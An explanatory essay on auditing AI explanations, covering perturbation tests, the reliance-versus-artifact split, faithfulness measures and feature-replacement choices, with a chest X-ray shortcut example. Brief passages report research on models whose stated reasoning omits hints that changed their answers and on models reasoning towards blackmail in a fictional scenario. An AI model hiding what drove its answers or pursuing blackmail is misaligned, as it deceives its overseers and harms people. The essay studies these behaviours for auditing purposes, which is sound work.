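# Allocating the burden of proof when auditing AI explanations under distribution shift

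## What an explanation audit tests and why its result can be ambiguous

An explanation of an AI model's output is a claim about which inputs, features or reasoning steps the output depended on. Developers and researchers produce explanations because a neural network computes its output from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for an answer from those numbers. An explanation audit checks whether the claim is true of the model. The common method is a perturbation test, in which the auditor removes or alters something named in the explanation, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes.

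Explanations take several forms. Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its part in one prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as distributing credit or blame among the features. For images, developers usually display the numbers as a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the regions with the highest scores. An explanation of a text classifier may instead be a selected rationale, a short list of the words that led to the decision. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) represents a rationale as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every word the explanation keeps. Large language models also produce stated reasoning, or chain of thought, which is text the model generates before its answer. Readers tend to take this text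 as an account of how the model reached the answer.

Any of these can be wrong about the model. Sarpong and Commey compared six attribution methods on four tasks and report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and point to the lack of a ground truth, because to know the right explanation, one would already have to know how the model reasons internally. Inspecting the heat map by eye does little to help. If it highlights an odd region, the model may have used that region or the attribution method may have failed, and the heat map would look the same either way.

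A model's stated reasoning can also omit what changed its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical case in which researchers add a misleading hint to a question and the model switches its answer to match, but its written reasoning hardly changes and never mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this kind of experiment on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. When the hint changed the answer, the worst model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 39.7 percent of the time, and the best did so 89.9 percent of the time. These rates depend partly on the grader, since Young also found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results spanning 12.9 percentage points.

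The auditor may be the developer's own validation team, a hospital or bank considering buying the system, an outside firm or a regulator. The verdict can matter a great deal, because people may need the explanation to challenge a decision. In February 2025 the European Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. According to *European Court rules that a data subject is entitled to an explanation* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, IDPC, the customer has a right to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision. *Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation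 BEUC, calls that right essential for redress. If the explanation is false, the customer spends the appeal contesting a factor that the model never used.

### A deletion test on a chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a company sells a classifier that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. Technicians put a small marker in the corner of each X-ray, and the markers differ between hospitals. The developer says that the classifier's output depends on how the lungs look, not on the marker.

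A buyer has reason to check whether a model relies on shortcuts. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the films from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so the hospital alone was a strong clue to the diagnosis. A network they trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95 percent of the NIH test films, and heat maps showed that it had learned to detect a metal token in the corner. Because the heat maps came from this network and not from the pneumonia classifier, they show that the token was available as a shortcut but not how much the pneumonia classifier relied on it.

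To find out, the auditor can run a deletion test, a perturbation test that removes the feature entirely. The auditor picks a film for which the classifier returns a pneumonia probability of 0.80, covers the marker with a black rectangle, leaves every other pixel unchanged and runs the classifier again. The probability falls by 0.12, to 0.68. Because one film is weak evidence, the auditor repeats the test on several hundred and finds the same average fall.

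On one reading, the developer's claim is false. The marker gave the classifier information about the hospital, which raised the predicted probability of pneumonia, and the probability fell when the auditor covered the marker. But the training data contained no films with a black rectangle in the corner. A network's response to images so unlike its training data can be more or less arbitrary, so the fall of 0.12 might be a response to the rectangle and have nothing to do with the marker underneath.

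### Reliance and artifact

Write D for the measured change, and let R, for reliance, be the part of it due to losing the information in the marker. A, for artifact, is the part due to the altered film being out-of-distribution (OOD), that is, unlike the data the model was trained on. Then

D = R + A.

The split is defined only relative to a comparison film. Let f be the classifier's output, x the original film, x′ the painted one, and x\* an ordinary film of the same patient whose marker carries no information about the hospital. Assuming x\* and x′ match in everything else the classifier might use, reliance is R = f(x) − f(x\*) and the artifact is A = f(x\*) − f(x′). They add up to D = f(x) − f(x′). The auditor knows that f(x) is 0.80 and f(x′) is 0.68, but usually has no x\* to run. The deletion test returns 0.12 whether f(x\*) is 0.70, which would make reliance 0.10 and the artifact 0.02,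 or 0.79, which would make reliance 0.01 and the artifact 0.11.

Hase and colleagues object to this way of talking. They argue that for a single trained model, there is no ambiguity about why the output fell, because someone replaced the features and the prediction changed. Asking what the model would have done if the altered input had been familiar, they argue, means asking about a different model with different training data. The objection is fair, and it is why R has to refer to a stated comparison input, x\*. Reliance defined through x\* is a fact about the model under audit, because x\* is a film that this model could be given in ordinary use. Hase and colleagues also think OOD inputs are a problem, but for a different reason. The model had no data from which to learn a response to them, so its response depends on things like the random numbers that initialised the training, which people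 don't expect an explanation to reflect.

Several experiments show that A can be large. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. When they trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, accuracy recovered to 63.53 percent, so most of the information needed for the task was still in the damaged images. Retraining is one of several remedies, but the retrained network is no longer the one under audit. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, and the same type of network gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle" whether the patches covered the most or the least relevant parts of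 the picture. They then deleted the regions ranked highest by four different explanations, one of which was random. The network changed its answer at about the same rate for all four, so the deletion test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a similar example from medical imaging in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. A classifier correctly labels a brain scan "tumor", but when irrelevant parts of the scan are masked, it changes the label to "healthy" even though the tumor is still visible. Across many scans, the errors also tend towards "healthy". An artifact with that bias would produce the kind of fall that the auditor saw on the chest film.

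It is less clear how far these results apply to a small rectangle in a corner. Hooker and colleagues deleted most of each image, and Sridhar and colleagues note that the distortion grows with the fraction masked, whereas a marker may take up only one or two percent of a film. It is reasonable to expect a smaller artifact there, but a fall of 0.12 is small too, and the auditor needs to know how the two compare. Using a gentler fill than black does not resolve this, since Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found that the fills they tested either left information behind or pushed the images further from the training data. Realistic edits leave some doubt as well. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add diseases to normal chest X-rays, and radiologists judged 93 percent of the edited films realistic. Four existing classifiers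 then raised their scores for diseases that the generator had not been asked to add. Cooke and colleagues read this as a sign of shortcuts, but they concede that the films may contain subtle changes that no human reader can see, and an enlarged heart often appeared without being requested.

Reliance can be real. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, swapped the markers that show left and right between COVID-positive and COVID-negative films. The classifiers' output moved towards the class usually associated with the new marker, significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. An auditor who attributed every drop to unfamiliar pixels would have missed this reliance on the markers.

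The artifact can also hide the reliance by having the opposite sign. If R is 0.12 and the black rectangle pushes the probability up by 0.12, the auditor measures no change. Something like this happens with text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied language models reasoning towards blackmail in a fictional scenario, and inserted sentences into the reasoning that might deter them. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the outcome. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases removing the blackmail entirely. Macar and colleagues attributed the difference to distribution shift and to the models correcting what looked like an error. Someone who had tried only the handwritten edits might have concluded that the reasoning played no part in the decision.

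### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it runs on. The auditor creates one with the paintbrush, and a hospital creates one when it uses the classifier and its patients, scanners or markers differ from those in the training data. Zech and colleagues measured the effect of changing hospitals with the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Their classifier reached 0.931 on new films from the two hospital systems that supplied its training data and 0.815 on films from a third. DeGrave and colleagues found that their COVID-19 classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on outside data.

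The shift that the auditor creates distorts the measurement, so D no longer measures reliance accurately, even for the films under test. A change of population leaves D correct for those films, but D may not hold for other patients' films, including those the model is used on after the audit. Good performance at a new hospital can't replace the deletion test. DeGrave and colleagues showed that some shortcuts, such as the way patients are positioned for the X-ray, carry over from one dataset to another, so a classifier that uses them can score well on both.

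### Errors, and why "Type I" is a slippery name

A statistical test starts with a null hypothesis, which stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough, much as a court presumes innocence. Rejecting a true null is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. The significance level, α, is the highest Type I error rate the tester will accept. Power is the probability of rejecting the null when a particular alternative is true. With α at 5 percent and power at 80 percent, a tester will on average reject at most 5 of every 100 true nulls and miss the alternative in 20 of every 100 cases where it is true.

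Researchers already use hypothesis tests on explanations. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports a deletion test on 30 sales series, in which the researchers masked each series in order of supposed importance and again in random order. Their null hypothesis was that the average difference between the two effects was zero. They repeated the test with five random seeds and rejected the null every time, with p-values of roughly 0.0001 or less. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null were true.) Random masking is a sensible comparison because it cancels any artifact that both orders share, but an artifact that is stronger in one order would remain, and the p-value does not show whether there is one.

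In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson gave the treatment of the two errors its classical form. The tester caps the Type I error rate at α and then, among all the tests that respect the cap, picks the one with the fewest Type II errors. When the null and the alternative each fix the probability of every possible result, the best test rejects the null if the ratio

(probability of the data under the alternative) / (probability of the data under the null)

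exceeds a threshold, which the tester sets so that the Type I error rate comes out at α.

In the chest film example, suppose the null is that R is 0.10 and A is 0.02, and the alternative is that R is 0.01 and A is 0.11. Both predict an average fall of 0.12, and if they also predict the same scatter around it, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the auditor observes. Any test rejects the null equally often whether it is true or false, so with α at 5 percent, the power is at most 5 percent. Testing ten thousand films instead of several hundred estimates D more precisely but gives no information about how D divides between R and A.

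The audit still needs a null hypothesis, and the choice of null changes what each error name means. The developer claims that the classifier ignores the marker. The table follows the usual convention of keeping the null when the test fails to reject it.

| Null hypothesis | Type I error | Type II error |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier relies on the marker | Accepting the developer's claim when it is false | Refusing the developer's claim when it is true |
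| The classifier ignores the marker | Refusing the developer's claim when it is true | Accepting the developer's claim when it is false |

An auditor who promises to keep Type I errors below 5 percent is promising to protect patients if the null hypothesis is that the claim about the model is false, but to protect the developer if the null is that the claim is true. It is safer to name the errors by what happens to the claim. Whichever statement is the null, a false pass means accepting a false claim, and a false rejection means refusing a true one.

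An artifact can cause either a false pass or a false rejection, depending on the claim being tested. The developer claimed that the classifier uses the lungs and that it ignores the marker. Suppose that painting over any part of a film lowers the predicted probability. Painting over the lungs then seems to confirm the first claim, even if the classifier barely uses the lungs, and leads to a false pass. Painting over the marker counts against the second claim, even if it is true, and leads to a false rejection. The two errors also harm different people. After a false pass, a hospital may trust a classifier that goes wrong wherever the markers change, while a false rejection keeps a sound product from the developer's customers and their patients. Sridhar and colleagues also warn that a malicious developer can exploit how models behave on altered inputs to hide the use of attributes such as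 race or gender. When the data fit reliance and artifact equally well, it remains to be decided which error the audit should risk and who should have to resolve the doubt.

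## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents how the model behaves on a particular input. An auditor can't test this definition because it doesn't specify a quantity to measure. Three formulas are widely used to measure faithfulness, and each compares the model's output on the original input, f(x), with its output on an altered input.

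Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, applies to explanations that give every feature a score. The auditor alters the input many times, and for each alteration I uses the scores φ to predict how far the output should fall. Infidelity is the average squared error of those predictions:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

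The altered input is x − I, and the predicted fall, φ·I, is the sum of each feature's score times the amount subtracted from that feature. If the predicted fall in probability from painting over the hospital marker is 0.02 and the actual fall is 0.12, the squared error for that alteration is 0.01.

The other two formulas apply to explanations that pick out a set of features S, such as a short list of words. They come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text classifiers:

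sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only S kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with S removed)

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the words in S should support the output by themselves, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the output's probability should fall sharply without those words.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a small example in which the three formulas disagree. A model has four features, all present, and returns a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity here uses those four removals, and S is the set of the two features that an explanation scores highest.

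| Explanation's scores for features 1 to 4 | Set S | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it ranks last on the other two measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The other two explanations swap places depending on which of those measures the auditor uses. The rankings differ because a feature's value depends on what else is in the input when it is removed, not because of measurement error. Feature 1 is worth 12 points when the other three features are present, but features 1 and 2 alone support a score of only 1. A developer with any of these explanations could choose a measure that ranks it first.

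Fixing the formula doesn't remove all of this freedom. Yeh and colleagues derived the explanation that minimises infidelity for a given set of alterations, and it changes with the set. Very small changes to one feature at a time favour the model's gradient, while deleting one feature at a time favours occlusion, a method that scores features by deleting them. Several established methods each minimise infidelity for some set of alterations.

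Shanklin and colleagues express such measures as three decisions: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one number. For comprehensiveness, the auditor removes S and measures the fall in the output; with only one altered input, there is nothing to combine. For infidelity, the auditor uses many altered inputs, computes a squared error for each, and averages the errors. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how they rank explanations. The scheme does not cover measures that retrain the model.

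They conclude that the measures disagree because the explanations are ambiguous. A list of words can mean that the output depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", either may be enough, so deleting one may change nothing. Shanklin and colleagues therefore ask for an argument that a measure suits how people will use the explanation. They leave open whether the choice of replacement for a removed feature is part of the claim or part of the measurement. It helps to separate the two in the chest film example, where the ordinary comparison film x\* is part of the claim and the painted film x′ is the auditor's attempt to measure it.

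### Reasons for refusing credit

Their test case is credit denial, where the law requires accurate reasons. A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice stating the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circulars on complex algorithms in 2025, but the statute and this interpretation still apply, and a 2026 change to the regulation kept the notice requirement. Neither the statute nor the interpretation prescribes a method for finding the reasons.

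Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing which factors to name in a refusal notice. It starts from the profile of an approved applicant and switches the factors to the refused applicant's values one by one, in every possible order. Each factor's average effect on the score is its Shapley value, a measure used in game theory to divide a joint result among contributors. The notice names the factors with the largest values.

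The result depends on which approved applicant is chosen for comparison. The bank's illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short of qualifying. The regulation partly supports them, since one of its example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.

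The law gives less help when factors interact. Suppose that a short credit history and high card utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. (The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) A past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule assigns 2 each to the short history and the high utilisation, so a notice with room for two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. If the utilisation figure is wrong, correcting it would remove the whole 4, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Changing one factor at a time fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, because removing one leaves the penalty in place and neither seems to matter. Shanklin and colleagues don't settle which rule a lender should use.

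### What an explanation should reflect

All of these formulas take the altered input as given. Hase and colleagues see no ambiguity about why a single model's output fell, but they still object to out-of-distribution inputs because the results don't match what people expect to learn from an explanation.

They suggest that people expect a feature's importance to reflect how the model learned to treat that feature as evidence. They call an explanation that conveys something else "socially misaligned", a term borrowed from Jacovi and Goldberg. Their example is a language model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, the researcher replaces it with a placeholder token and records the change in the predicted probability. Each input is one word, so every altered input is just the placeholder, which never appeared in the training data. Suppose two copies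 of the model, trained from different random seeds, both give "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one returns 0.50 for the placeholder and the other 0.90. The importance of "excellent" is then 0.45 in one copy and 0.05 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word.

The argument depends on a premise about people that Hase and colleagues assert without measuring, and they grant that different groups may read importance scores differently. They also acknowledge that the random seed affects outputs on ordinary inputs, so the seed's influence alone isn't enough to show that an output is an artifact. In some audits, the response to a strange input is the right thing to measure. If a hospital blacks out markers for privacy before running the classifier, films with a black rectangle are ordinary inputs there. The painted film is then the proper comparison, and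 the whole fall of 0.12 counts as reliance.

R is defined relative to x\*, so its value can change with the choice of x\*, even among realistic films. Suppose the classifier returns 0.80 with the film's own marker, 0.79 with a second hospital's marker and 0.65 with a third's. Reliance is 0.01 relative to the second hospital and 0.15 relative to the third, and both figures are correct.

### Should the replacement fit the rest of the input?

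Features usually vary together, so anyone who replaces one must decide whether the new value has to agree with the others. Conditional replacement draws a value that is plausible given the other features. Independent replacement, also called marginal or interventional replacement, draws from the feature's overall distribution and ignores the rest of the input.

In a simple example, two features are always equal, and each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The model returns the first and never reads the second, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. On the input under test, both are 1. With conditional replacement, the auditor replaces the first feature with a value that is plausible when the second is 1. The only such value is 1, so the output doesn't change, and the measured reliance on the only feature the model reads is zero. With independent replacement, the new value is 0 half the time, so the output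 falls by 0.5 on average. But the input (0, 1) never occurs in the data. The formula determines this model's output there, whereas a neural network would have had no example from which to learn one.

Conditional replacement can also credit a feature that the model does not use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this using Shapley values for the same pair of features. The expected output is 0.5 when neither feature is known. Learning either one raises it to 1, because each determines the other, and learning the remaining one adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25. With independent replacement, the feature the model uses gets 0.5 and the other gets 0. Janzing and colleagues defend this result on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, however the real things they describe are related,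 and a researcher can set one input while leaving the others alone.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) take the opposing view in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (the region of possible inputs where real data lie). They built a synthetic problem with 20 features, in which the first five made certain points outliers, and trained a detector that identified the outliers perfectly. Independent replacement failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of explanations when the data had little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. It had produced mixed-up inputs that themselves looked like outliers to the detector. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors.

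Frye and colleagues also trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model agreed with the original on 98.5 percent of the data. Independent replacement put the new model's reliance on sex at zero, while conditional replacement gave much the same explanation for both models. Frye and colleagues argue that conditional replacement exposes a hidden dependence, because a model can reconstruct sex from the other fields. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the new model had stopped using the sex field. Both descriptions can be true, so an auditor has to know whether the claim is about the field or about the information in it.

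Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between independent and conditional rankings should depend on the purpose. For loan applicants who want to know what to change, they ranked features both ways and set the top ones to their average values. Changing the features from the independent ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of those 40. The distinction is useful, but the experiments provide little evidence about artifacts. Both used linear models, whose response to an odd combination of inputs follows directly from their coefficients. The loan test also changed features without adjusting the others, which is close to how the independent ranking is computed.

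Later work has added options, but Sarpong and Commey describe the dispute as ongoing. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of which features cause which others in the real world. *RelShap* (2026) describes a compromise that excludes altered inputs that a second model classifies as unrealistic, so the explanation may depend on that model's quality. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses independent replacement by default and reports the effect of switching to conditional replacement. Users' preferences are a poor guide to choosing a method. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws every missing feature separately, which makes unrealistic inputs more common.

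For the hospital marker, independent replacement is the better choice. Suppose the rest of the film reveals the hospital, through the scanner's contrast or the way technicians position patients. Conditional replacement then puts back the same hospital's marker, so the auditor finds no reliance even if the classifier depends heavily on the marker. Drawing a marker at random from all the hospitals breaks the link between marker and hospital, as the definition of x\* requires. The causal view also supports independent replacement, because the hospital influences both the marker and the rest of the film, and neither of those causes the other.

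The drawback is that the comparison film pairs one hospital's scanner with another's marker. The classifier may never have seen that pairing, though it is probably much less strange than a black rectangle. The test also can't show that the classifier ignores the hospital, because the classifier may recognise the hospital from the scanner alone. A buyer worried about that needs a claim about the hospital, tested with a different comparison film.

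### Reliance claims and non-reliance claims

The developer says that the classifier reads the lungs and ignores the marker. The first half is a reliance claim, which states that the model's use of a feature is at least a stated amount. The second is a non-reliance claim, which states that its use of a feature is below a stated amount. They need separate tests because a classifier can use both the lungs and the marker, so evidence that it reads the lungs does not show whether it also uses the marker.

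The claim that a network ignores a marker needs to specify an amount, because it is almost untestable if taken literally. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. In the strictest sense, changing the feature never changes the output at any possible input, including inputs that could never occur. One pair of films that differ only in the marker and get different outputs would refute this, but no finite number of unchanged outputs would prove it. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) counts only combinations that can occur, but its definition still gives a yes or no rather than a size. A network that takes in every pixel will rarely give exactly the same output when the marker changes. The useful claim is that the output changes by less than a margin m, which the auditor fixes before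 the test.

A non-reliance claim is too easy to satisfy if it uses a weaker sense of irrelevance. Raskutti and colleagues call a feature conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. In one of their examples, two features are always equal and the model averages them, f(x₁, x₂) = ½x₁ + ½x₂. Each feature is conditionally irrelevant, so a developer could truthfully call both irrelevant in this sense, even though the model uses no other features. The same problem arises if a film carries a hospital token and a left-right marker that also differs between hospitals. A claim about "the markers" should cover both, and the auditor should replace them together.

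An average can also hide the classifier's use of a marker. Suppose that swapping markers lowers the probability by 0.10 on films from a hospital where pneumonia is common and raises it by 0.10 on films from one where it is rare. Over equal numbers of films the average change is zero, so the marker appears to have no effect even though the classifier uses it on every film. Reporting each hospital separately avoids this cancellation, and the auditor can still write D = R + A for each one.

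The scale of the output matters too. The fall in probability from 0.80 to 0.68 equals a fall of 0.63 in log-odds. The same fall in log-odds would lower a film's probability from 0.98 only to about 0.96, so a classifier can look insensitive on the probability scale merely because it was already confident.

The claim must also specify its subject. *xplainfi* (2026), a software package for measuring feature importance, distinguishes between importance for one fixed model, for the learning algorithm that produced it, and for the real relationship between features and outcome. The hospital is buying one particular classifier, so the claim should be about that model.

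Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies, which includes the model and its output, the definition of a feature, and the reference input. An audit also needs an item the checklist lacks, the amount of reliance that would make a claim false. Testable versions of the two halves of the developer's explanation might read as follows, where the margins m₁ and m₂ need not be equal.

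| Item | Non-reliance claim about the marker | Reliance claim about the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version on sale, with fixed weights | The version on sale, with fixed weights |
| Output | Predicted probability of pneumonia | Predicted probability of pneumonia |
| Feature | All hospital-specific markers on the film, replaced together | Both lungs |
| Films covered | Ordinary films from each hospital named in the claim | Films of patients with pneumonia from the same hospitals |
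| Comparison film x\* | The same film with markers drawn at random from all the hospitals | A film of the same patient with clear lungs and the same markers |
| Summary | Average of f(x) − f(x\*), separately for each hospital | Average of f(x) − f(x\*), separately for each hospital |
| Amount | Between −m₁ and m₁ at every hospital | At least m₂ at every hospital |

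## Measuring how much of the effect could be an artifact

The deletion test on the hospital marker gives D = R + A, and no measurement at the marker can separate R from the artifact, A. An auditor can still learn about the artifact, either by altering things for which R is already known or by making the altered film less strange. The goal is to find the artifact bound, a, which is the largest plausible size of the artifact left in the result. Some methods need only the finished model, so an auditor would normally try those first. Others involve training new models, which usually requires the developer's data.

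### Negative controls

A negative control is an alteration of something known not to matter. The auditor paints the same black rectangle over a part of the chest film that has no bearing on the diagnosis or the hospital, and records the change, C. Reliance on that part is zero, so C consists entirely of artifact. Subtracting it gives

D − C = R + (A − C).

If a rectangle elsewhere lowers the probability by 0.08, the corrected change is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04. The correction requires one extra run of the classifier per film. It assumes that the rectangle has the same effect in both places, and any difference, A − C, stays in the result.

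The control has to match the shape of the alteration as well as its area. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, erased half of every image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Networks trained on the images with scattered erasure reached 71 percent accuracy, and those trained on the images with a rectangle erased reached 28 percent. Both methods ignored what was in the picture, but a rectangle can remove a bird's whole head, while scattered erasure leaves neighbouring pixels that show roughly what was there.

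On an X-ray, control regions should also be about as bright as the marker. The corners of a film are often nearly black, so a black rectangle in an empty corner changes almost nothing, and C comes out near zero even if the classifier would react badly to a rectangle over a bright marker. Even controls matched for brightness don't reproduce one unusual feature of the painted film, its lack of a visible marker.

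It is also hard to know that the classifier doesn't rely on a region. A radiologist can confirm that a patch of shoulder is medically irrelevant, but the classifier may still rely on it. C then includes some of that reliance, so the subtraction removes the wrong amount. Using many regions makes a single bad one easier to notice.

### More natural replacements

An auditor can also try to make A smaller, for example by filling in missing pixels from their surroundings. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, replaced each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and added a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where missing pixels are next to each other, the averages form a set of linear equations that a computer can solve quickly. A network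 trained to spot the replaced pixels made almost no mistakes when the fill was a constant colour, and far more when it was the neighbour average.

That fill suits a small marker on a plain background, but if every training film had a marker, a film without one is still unusual. Pasting in another hospital's marker comes closer to the comparison film x\* and leaves only editing traces, such as a visible edge or a change in grain. For an unusually good negative control, the auditor can paste in a marker from a different film taken at the same hospital. The classifier's information about the hospital stays the same, so R is zero almost by construction, and the editing leaves the same kind of traces.

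For text, researchers can measure how natural a replacement is by the probability a language model assigns to the resulting sentence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, counted an altered film review as OOD if its probability was lower than that of 99 percent of the original sentences. They tested two versions of Google's small language model Gemma-2b, a general instruction-following version and one they had fine-tuned to classify reviews. The ranges in the table cover three attribution methods for choosing which words to replace.

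| Replacement for the chosen words | OOD, instruction-following model | OOD, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| A mask symbol | 93.3–98.5% | 0.0–0.5% |
| An "unknown word" symbol | 97.3–99.8% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Blocking attention to the words | 62.6–80.9% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Erasing the words | 19.9–81.4% | 0.3–2.3% |
| New text from two Pythia models | 1.3–2.6% | 0.4–1.3% |
| New text from GPT-J | 6.4–10.9% | 0.7–2.0% |

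Generated text was far more natural for the instruction-following model, although the choice of generator mattered. The same mask symbol was out of distribution for one version of Gemma but not the other, so an auditor can't assume that a replacement that is harmless for one model will be harmless for another. Even when a model assigns a sentence an ordinary probability, its answer may still be affected by an artifact.

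Generated replacements pose another problem for measuring R. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh told the generator to write text that favours the rival label, to see how few words it had to change to flip the answer. Such text removes the original evidence and adds evidence for the rival label, so the change in output can overstate the model's reliance on the original words. An auditor needs a replacement that is neutral in the sense of x\*.

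The same is true of the image method in Cohen, Chefer and Wolf's (2025) *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*. They found, as Jain and colleagues had with blacked-out patches, that tests using the usual fills for removed pixels often hardly distinguish real explanations from random ones, and that blurring or averaging the pixels does not fix this. They had the image generator Stable Diffusion redraw the highlighted region as the classifier's second choice, and counted a success only if the classifier switched to that class. This excludes switches to irrelevant classes such as "jigsaw puzzle". The method took ten redrawings per explanation and worked only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw. When the highlighted region covered more than half the image, the generator often just added a second object.

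### Training the model to expect altered inputs

Another approach is to train the model on altered inputs so that they are no longer out of distribution. Hase and colleagues call this counterfactual training. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label that kept a random 5 to 50 percent of the words. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. On texts with words removed, the new models were up to 22.9 points more robust than models trained the standard way.

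The explanation scores changed much more. For each text, Hase and colleagues used random search to look for the set of words with the best score. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the comprehensiveness of the best sets fell from 55.78 to 31.62 points. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, sufficiency worsened from −1.54 to 15.38. Hase and colleagues conclude that scores are easier to improve when the altered inputs are out of distribution, because it is easier to find some set of words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. The 24-point drop on BoolQ is not a clean measure of the artifact, because a model trained to answer from fragments may also use the words differently.

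That difference stops being a problem if the developer sells the model that had the extra training, because the auditor then tests the actual product. A buyer who expects to audit a chest classifier could ask in advance for some of the training films to have random rectangles painted on them. The method is less useful for a finished product, and Hase and colleagues can't guarantee that it removes all influence of the random seed.

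Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) offer a version for models that are already trained in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fraction β of each input. To test an explanation, they remove a random selection of the features it ranks highest, keeping the total within β so that it doesn't exceed what the copy was fine-tuned on. They use the same copy to test every explanation.

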